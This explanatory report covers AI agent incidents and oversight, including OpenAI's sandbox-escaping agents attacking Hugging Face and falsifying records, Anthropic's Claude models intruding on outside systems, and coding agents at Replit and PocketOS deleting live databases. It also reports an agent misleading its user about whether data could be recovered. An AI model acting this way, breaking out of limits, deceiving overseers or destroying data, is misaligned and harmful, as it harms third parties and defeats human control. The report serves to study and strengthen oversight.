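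OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. The agents had already worked out answers that would pass, but believed the grader would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. Agents that expect oversight may behave better because of it, but they may also try to defeat it.

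About 7% of the records METR examined contained tool results that an agent had falsified. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out more sophisticated ones. This weakens the assumption that an auditor can learn what happened by reading the record afterwards.

### The limits of a six-day inquiry

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates to be examined, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims. OpenAI's account of what training had rewarded therefore rests on its own analysis.

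The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where it notes otherwise. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it considered whether the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings.

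Three people examined about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was far too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

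The counts are more reliable than the accounts of what the agents were thinking. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. It reached that coverage only on its third visit. For the first two, it had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected, and it substantially revised its report after receiving more. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a less complete report.

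### Why hindsight flatters a safeguard

OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards it uses in its products, and has since tried some of them on the incident. In preliminary experiments, its production reviewer, auto-review, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

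These results are encouraging, since a safeguard that missed a known incident would be a poor defence against the next one. But catching a known incident is weak evidence that a monitor will catch a different one. Suppose any one monitor design has a 20% chance of catching a particular incident. A team that tries ten unrelated designs has an 89% chance of finding at least one that catches it, but that design still has only a 20% chance of catching a different incident. OpenAI has not said how many designs it tried, but it says hindsight helped it get better at finding this type of behaviour in its retrospective reviews.

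OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so staff might have had to find the correct alert among many false ones. The company does not say how many runs it used to test the reviewer either.

Flagging most of the dangerous actions may not be enough when hundreds of agents cooperate. If 700 agents each attempted one dangerous action and the reviewer stopped 90% of those actions, 70 would succeed, and the agents behind them could share what they had gained with the others.

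A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have given up, in which case the reviewer would have prevented everything that followed, or they might have looked for another route. The test could therefore understate or overstate the reviewer's value.

OpenAI reports an even larger effect from its ordinary product instructions and harness, which could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is also preliminary, but it suggests that a developer should not remove instructions about staying in bounds just because it has to remove other safeguards for a test.

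A fairer test would plant kinds of misconduct that the monitor's designers had not seen during ordinary work. The company would also measure false alarms and how long staff took to stop the run. Response time matters here because OpenAI says it would have had an alert a day before the breach, but it had already received one about two weeks before that.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's new rules address that delay. Its monitors now cover more of its research work, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

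On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a run continue after a severe alert. This should lead to more unnecessary pauses, but delaying an internal test usually does far less harm than a breach of another company's systems.

Agents can do a lot in even an hour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. The most dangerous actions therefore need a check before they run. Anthropic has built such a check for its own tests. When the check detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

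The 30-minute rule also depends on staff taking alerts seriously. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. If OpenAI's monitor raises too many false alerts, its staff may get used to dismissing them within the half hour. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the teams that handle alerts review a sample of the dismissed ones.

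### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January. The search had relied on an agent to find the relevant records and had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the incident in August while gathering records for METR, before METR had begun work, and disclosed it in September.

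| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke out of their sandbox | A faulty setup left the connection open |
| Agents involved | About 700 attacked together | Seven runs, each with one agent working alone |
| Concealment | Some falsified parts of their records | Anthropic found none |
| How the company found out | Staff followed up an alert, after Hugging Face had announced a breach | It searched old records |
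| Longest delay before discovery | About a week after the breach ended | About seven months |

Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but finding all four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. The designers also knew about all four when they built the search.

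Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and appeared to believe the systems they attacked were simulated. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company also told Congress that a faulty setup best explained the incidents, and later backed away from that statement. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly.

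It reached this view by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic first took as a hopeful sign. In most reruns it kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

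Anthropic also tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught them, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three. But a new monitor that reads records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. This failure is more informative than the successes because the monitor's designers already knew about the incident.

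OpenAI and Anthropic had both been monitoring their coding agents more closely than their model evaluations. OpenAI's earlier monitor focused on internal coding. Anthropic admits that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those run by outside partners, where it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Cybersecurity evaluations needed at least as much monitoring as coding because they combine capable models, weak safeguards and instructions to attack something.

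### Who should investigate?

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out how the misbehaviour arose in training and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

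The six-day inquiry at OpenAI did not meet this standard, because the cause was outside its scope. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Employees can share confidential information with METR, and METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents.

The case for outside scrutiny rests on more than failed tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. It also documents 44 actual incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

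Outsiders can also challenge a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Publication remains a weak point. In November, METR released a redacted report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A company may have good reason to keep technical details private, but readers then have to take part of METR's judgement on trust. A government body that could read the full version would provide a second check without giving the details to competitors.

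### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to be present before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the evaluators would have "employee-like access", and companies would have to assess risks before using a new model internally. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* adds that evaluators would judge whether companies' safety practices were adequate and verify that they worked as described.

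An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned in May that agents were reaching the internet, or questioned the decision of 27 June. But to prevent the breach, the evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the run, or quick access to someone who had it, because a written report would have come too late.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and in September President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged other companies to use outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody has settled who will pay these evaluators, what they may see or whom they will report to. OpenAI later fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.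 Whichever account is right, evaluators need clear rules about what staff may tell them, because employees who fear for their jobs will say little.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR receives money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluation was biased, but an evaluator that earns that much from one customer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing the evaluator. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* raises the concern that the industry relies too heavily on trust in METR alone and that voluntary access will not last without legislation.

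David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, opposes the wider programme. In August he criticised an earlier plan for a federal body to test models before release, calling the body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would slow American companies, help China and become "pure regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. According to Axios, he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

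His argument about delay is strongest against approval before release, where a finished model might wait months to be tested. It is weaker against embedded evaluators, who can do much of their work during development. The concern about competition is also reasonable, since a small company would struggle to host a permanent team of evaluators, but legislators could require this only of the few companies with the most capable models. Anthropic may well benefit from the rules it proposes, but that does not refute the case for checking companies whose agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

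Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, rather than slow its development.

### Does incident-reporting law reach unreleased models?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack. The duty might apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that played a smaller part.

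California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they say (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The California law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so it can cover unreleased models. Under the law, large developers also report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

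SB 53 requires incident reports only for a short list of critical incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, and if that deception had substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Amodei's plan would close some of this gap. The plan would cover training and internal use as well as release, and require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Rep. Whitesides's office describes a narrower bill that would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much AI is speeding up their research. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026)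 reports that legislation has largely stalled in Washington but could advance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

State officials are using their existing powers. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can uncover what a company left out of its account, but only after officials know there is something to investigate. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

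## Why do businesses that use agents need oversight of their own?

An organisation that deploys an agent built on someone else's model usually cannot retrain that model. It can choose a different model, write instructions, limit what the agent can access and check what it does. The model's developer doesn't know the organisation's rules and permissions, and if the agent oversteps them, the organisation and its customers bear most of the loss.

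A deployer also learns slowly from its own experience. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 runs. A developer whose customers make 10 million runs could find about 100 examples and train against them. A firm that makes 2,000 runs a year has only a 2% chance of seeing the mistake in a given year. Even after a year without it, the firm can rule out only rates above about one in 670, by the rule of three.

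Developers publish too little safety testing for businesses to rely on. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents and found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 and no third-party testing for 23. A business that deploys an agent therefore has to rely mainly on its own safeguards. These could include monitoring the agent or giving it less access, and four incidents help to show which would have done more good.

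### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

Lemkin was the only person overseeing the agent. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's design gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He had also assumed that the app's test and live versions used separate databases, when they shared one.

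The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). According to Huang's essay, the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage, but The Register reports invented data as a separate complaint that began before the deletion. A rollback also reverses database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, so reading the manual would have been a better check than asking the agent. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

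A reviewer that knew about the code freeze could have stopped the agent from deleting the live data. A separate test database would have protected that data whatever the agent did. Replit announced one within days and now gives the agent a read-only copy of live data. Limiting the agent's access dealt with the worst harm, but SaaStr doubted that any of the changes would solve the smaller problem of enforcing a code freeze.

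### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login problem stopped it, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database and its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, explains that the agent used a credential he had created for managing web addresses. He did not know that it could also delete data.

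Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was watching from his computer but learned that something was wrong from text messages about failing systems.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when his only backup was three months old. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered everything.

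Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says narrower credentials existed but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. By either account, a narrower credential would have prevented the loss, and so would a delay. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

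A reviewer would have had good reason to block the command, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But reviewers miss some overeager actions, and might have missed this one.

Rob Price, co-founder of the agent platform Futuria, said at a conference reported by Mondaq that businesses think about their own agents but much less about how to protect themselves from other people's. Railway faced this risk when it received the agent's request, which it could not distinguish from one sent by any other authorised program. By delaying deletions, Railway protects all its customers, including those who have never checked their credentials.

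### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters.

Amazon says the incident affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Some accounts wrongly describe it as a general AWS outage. Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

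In the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. They also said the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

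Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the agent chose the deletion and the permissions allowed it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and a second engineer might have questioned the plan. Amazon seems to agree, since its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Outsiders have trouble learning from such cases. Amazon's retail site had several outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* gives Amazon's explanation that an engineer in that incident had acted on inaccurate advice from an AI tool.

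### Bad advice at Meta

A similar incident occurred at Meta the same month. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. When an employee followed the advice, it exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no right to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but says that "no user data was mishandled".

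If the agent had been unable to post, the engineer would have had to read the answer first. That might have helped, but the engineer could still have believed the advice and passed it on. The damage came from a change that a person made with legitimate access, so the best point for a check was at that change, when someone who understood the data could have asked who would be able to see it afterwards. A monitor on data access could also have shortened the two hours.

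### Would access limits have been enough?

| Incident | Oversight in place | Check that could have stopped it | Would an access limit have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Repeated written instructions | A reviewer that enforced the freeze | Yes, for the data |
| PocketOS | Written rules, with the founder watching | A reviewer that compared the deletion with the task | Yes |
| AWS | Approval by default, but no second approver | A second engineer | Yes |
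| Meta | None that stopped the agent posting | An expert check on the change to data access | Only in part |

This record supports the case for restricting agents instead of monitoring them. Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, makes the same argument in *Chasing AI Won't Save You From Ignoring Endpoint Security*. Existing monitoring tools often treated agents' unexpected actions as normal because the agents were using authorised access. Strict limits on what the agents could do would have stopped these actions even if nobody had recognised them as wrong.

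Srikumar and Nguyen answer that limits work only against failures that someone has predicted. The incidents support this, because in each one the company was mistaken about what the agent could reach. Lemkin thought he had two databases, Crane thought his credential only managed web addresses, and Amazon said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. A reviewer that checks whether a deletion fits the task doesn't need an accurate record of everyone's permissions. A deployer can also correct such mistakes easily by testing what each credential can do before an agent has access to it.

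News coverage also skews the record of agent failures toward sudden ones, such as a database deleted in seconds. Access limits work well against that kind of harm. An agent that grants slightly wrong refunds for six months probably won't get coverage, and it needs access to refunds to do its job, so someone has to check the refunds it grants.

### What it costs to keep and read the record

Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive.

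That depends on how the bank keeps them. Suppose it takes on 5,000 clients a day, each run has 60 steps, and each step adds 10 kilobytes of text. The new text comes to 3 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. But each model call includes the whole conversation so far, so a log that saves every call in full records the first step 60 times. Over a run, that log holds:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 60 = 1,830 steps' worth of text

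This is about 30 times as much data as the run contains, and the bank would store roughly 90 gigabytes a day. Saving only what each step adds avoids most of the duplication. A bank could afford to store either version, and having a model or a person read the log is likely to cost more than storing it.

Anthropic's experience with a different kind of check suggests how much that reading can cost. Its classifiers, which look for breaches of policy in a model's output, added about 23% to computing costs until the company began running a light check on everything and the full check only on what looked risky. That brought the added cost down to about 1%. The arithmetic is simple:

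added cost = cost of light check + share passed on × cost of full check

If the light check adds 0.5% and passes 2% of traffic to a full check that would add 23% if it ran on all traffic, the total added is just under 1%. But the full check can't catch harmful cases that the light check fails to pass on. If each check misses 10% of the harmful cases that reach it, together they miss 19%.

Even a business that can afford oversight may not have all the records it needs, because several suppliers hold them. At PocketOS, one company made the coding tool, another made the model and a third hosted the database. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that lists which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it opened, with privacy rules built in from the start. Until one exists, a deployer can ask for the records in its contracts. Sarah Murphy, a lawyer at the AI video company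 Colossyan, told the conference that a single AI product may come with hundreds of legal terms from different model providers, and that these terms can change at short notice. She advised buyers to settle a few non-negotiable terms instead of arguing over every clause. Quick access to an agent's records after an incident would be a sensible term to include.

### Who reads the alerts?

Cybersecurity teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of the people on these teams experience burnout. Alerts about agents may be harder to judge, because someone at the bank has to decide whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

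Suppose the agent makes a serious error with one in 1,000 of the bank's new clients, or five a day. A monitor flags 100 cases a day, including four of the five errors. If each case takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs 25 hours of expert time a day, or five experts reviewing for five hours each. They will find nothing wrong in 96 of the 100 cases. Halving the false alarms would cut the work to 13 hours a day.

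Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring each agent according to the harm it could do. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less attention than one that checks loan applications. They complain that the level of monitoring now depends on engineering budgets, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

How a company describes its agents may also affect oversight. Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, suggests thinking of an agent as a new member of staff, since no firm would hire thousands of people and arrange their supervision afterwards. But Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. Jones's comparison is useful for planning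 supervision, but a company would do well not to label an agent's work as that of an "AI employee".

### What surveys and vendors claim

IBM's research institute found that 55% of organisations are developing or deploying an operating model based on agents. IBM sells such systems, so this figure may be too high. Fewer organisations seem ready for an emergency. In early results from a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could halt one within an hour, which would have been far too slow for PocketOS. Huang reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.

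In a survey by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, 39% of respondents said that agents had reached systems they were not authorised to use. That figure counts companies where this has happened at least once, not how often it happens. These surveys show a need for oversight, but they don't show that it saves money, because none of them compares losses at firms that oversee their agents with losses at firms that don't.

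Vendors and consultancies sell what they call "guardian agents", which supervise a business's other agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera also sells a product called Agent Guardian. Even if all the cases are real, the count does not show how many the product would have stopped or how much harmless work it would have interrupted.

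A guardian agent's usefulness depends heavily on where it runs. At PocketOS, one inside the coding tool could have compared the deletion with what Crane had asked for, but one that watched only requests arriving at Railway would have seen a valid credential and a permitted command. At Meta, a guardian that checked the agent's tool calls might have blocked the forum post, but it would not have seen an employee act on the advice.

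Buyers should test a guardian agent, like any other overseer, on past mistakes made by their own agents. They should also count it as a risk. It needs to read sensitive records, so one more supplier will hold them, and if it can block actions, a fault in it could halt the business.

### When less human involvement makes sense

Companies buy agents largely to save labour, and checking can use up the saving. If checking a case takes the same time whichever cases people choose, then:

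net time saved per case = time the agent saves − share of cases checked × time per check

Suppose the bank's agent saves staff 30 minutes per client, or 2,500 hours a day:

| What people check | Checking time per day | Share of the saving used up |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 flagged cases, 15 minutes each | 25 hours | 1% |
| Every case, 15 minutes each | 1,250 hours | 50% |
| Every case, 30 minutes each | 2,500 hours | 100% |

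If the bank checks everything thoroughly, it is no better off than before unless the agent does better work than its staff. Checking only flagged cases takes almost no time by comparison, but the bank then depends on how often the monitor misses a problem. The table omits the losses that checking prevents, which may be worth far more than the hours spent on it.

Some executives want fewer actions to require human approval, so that systems can respond faster. At a security conference in March 2026, Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against an attack by agents. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google sells security services, but the argument is sound for actions such as cutting off a suspicious connection.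 Staff can restore the connection in minutes if the system was wrong, whereas waiting for approval could let an intruder in.

DeSousa's argument does not justify letting agents act without any check. PocketOS lost its database too quickly for its founder to intervene, so businesses have reason to use an automatic reviewer or a delay on deletions.

Sagar Shah, an associate partner at the consultancy McKinsey, expects human involvement to shrink as agents prove themselves. At the conference in September 2026, he forecast that a person would still approve consequential actions, or share in decisions that need judgement, in most live uses over the next 6 to 12 months. Within 24 to 36 months, he expects more repeatable work to move to supervision, where a person steps in only when something looks wrong. He added that the pace would depend on the risk of the work.

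Shah's plan is reasonable for repeatable work whose mistakes are quickly noticed and easy to reverse, such as sorting support tickets, once a company has measured how often its own agent errs. It is harder to defend for decisions like refusing a loan. The applicant may never learn that the agent made a mistake, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the agent is accurate.

### What the law asks of deployers

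The EU AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in two articles, and both apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

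Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. A deployer whose suppliers hold the records could therefore meet this duty and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

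The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Deployers can find the dates that bind them in the Act's latest text. The delay probably would not have affected the four incidents, because writing software and managing a company's own databases are not normally high-risk uses under the Act.

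Singapore's guidance fits such ordinary business agents better. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in 2026, calls for assessing risks beforehand, bounded permissions, human accountability, technical controls, testing and continuous monitoring, according to Huang's summary. PocketOS and Amazon would both have benefited from the advice on permissions. Huang objects that the framework still relies on identifying high-stakes actions in advance, so it may not catch a series of permitted steps that produces a result nobody authorised.

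The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is also voluntary, and it covers AI systems of every kind. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review explain that organisations that follow it are meant to define who oversees an AI system, and that its practical safety measures include the ability to shut down or modify a system. They point out that this works only if testing shows how a system will behave in use and a person can step in in time to make a difference.

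Finance has stricter rules. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and themselves, must supervise the automated systems they use as well as their staff, and name the people responsible. A firm can't escape liability for a faulty trading algorithm by blaming the software. The lawyers suggest that any company with a highly autonomous agent should likewise appoint a senior person who has the authority to pause it and understands it well enough to know when. Written procedures would state how the company monitors the agent, when it escalates a case and who reviews it.

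Choosing the person responsible for an agent can be difficult. James Cook of IBM gives the example of an agent that explains the parental leave policy, works out whether an employee qualifies, suggests a plan and files the request. If it makes a mistake, responsibility could lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process. The company should decide who is responsible before the agent starts work, or each department may assume that another is watching it.

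### Can a supervising agent satisfy a duty of human oversight?

A supervising agent cannot satisfy the EU duty by itself, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons (human beings). The finance rules also exclude this by requiring a named individual. Neither prevents that person from using a supervising agent as a tool, which may be the only effective way to oversee an agent that takes many actions.

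It is harder to say how much the person must still do. Suppose the bank's compliance manager sets the monitor's rules, reads the cases it flags, checks a random sample of the rest and can halt the agent. She can reasonably claim to oversee the agent, even though she never sees most of its actions. If she only receives a monthly summary written by the monitor, and has to ask another department to stop the agent, her oversight is largely a formality. The Act does not specify how much involvement between these two arrangements is enough, and regulators and courts have had little occasion to decide.

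Companies will want proof that a person approved an agent's high-risk operations. ISACA describes an emerging practice in which an agent must stop before such an operation, such as a money transfer, and wait for a person's cryptographic signature. The signature gives an auditor reliable evidence of who approved the transfer and when. It doesn't show that the person understood what they were signing, so the company would also have to record what the person saw, how long they had to decide, and how often they refused.

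## How can training, access limits, supervising agents and people be combined?

If a company required a signature for every action, approval fatigue would soon make the signatures worthless, so it has to reserve them for a few decisions and rely on other safeguards for the rest. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer database, with two million records, to a new server over three days. The website has to stay online, so customers will keep placing orders while the agent copies the data.

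### What each layer contributes

Training affects how often the agent attempts something harmful. A well-trained agent will rarely try to delete the old database to free space, and it will usually ask before discarding records that don't fit the new format. But it cannot learn from training which records this retailer must keep by law, and testing cannot show that it no longer makes rare mistakes.

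Access limits cap the damage from harmful attempts that remain after training. An agent that can only read the old database cannot delete it, even if it has misunderstood its task. Limits do little when the job requires the access. The agent has to write to the new database, so it can also fill it with wrong addresses.

Supervising agents can read every command, day and night, and judge whether it fits the task. But they miss some harmful actions, and when the instructions don't cover a case, they have no more information than the agent they supervise about what the retailer wants. People therefore have to decide what the migration is for, which exceptions to allow and what losses the retailer will accept, but they can't also read thousands of commands attentively.

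Put together, the layers work roughly like this:

expected loss = harmful attempts × share that permissions allow × share that supervising agents miss × average loss

If permissions allow 20% of harmful attempts and the supervising agents miss 17% of those, about one attempt in 30 succeeds. Halving any factor halves the expected loss, so a company can start with whichever is cheapest to improve. The 17% may be too low, though, because a harmful action within the agent's permissions looks more like ordinary work than one outside them.

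In May, OpenAI (2026) described a similar combination for its own coding agents in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Besides the sandbox and auto-review, the company requires approval before an agent contacts an unfamiliar network address, and fixed rules allow common harmless commands and block some dangerous ones. If a security tool raises an alert, another AI system reads the agent's logs and passes its analysis to security staff. These layers protect a company only where it applies them, and the test that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without several of OpenAI's usual safeguards.

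### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

A limit built into the software that carries out tool calls works even if someone has misled the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that enforces such limits by blocking every tool call that no rule allows. The gateway also hides any tool the rules would always forbid, so the agent doesn't waste time trying to use it.

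Making actions reversible limits the damage an agent can do without restricting its access. The retailer's agent copies records and leaves the originals in place, so fixing a bad copy takes only the time to make another. This doesn't help with secrecy, because nobody can recall customer data once it has leaked.

A third method, runtime verification, checks a running system's behaviour against a formal rule. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends it for language models because it needs only their visible behaviour, and nobody can yet verify their internal reasoning. The simplest rules apply to one request at a time. Others depend on what happened earlier, such as "switch the website to the new database only if the administrator approved this within the past hour".

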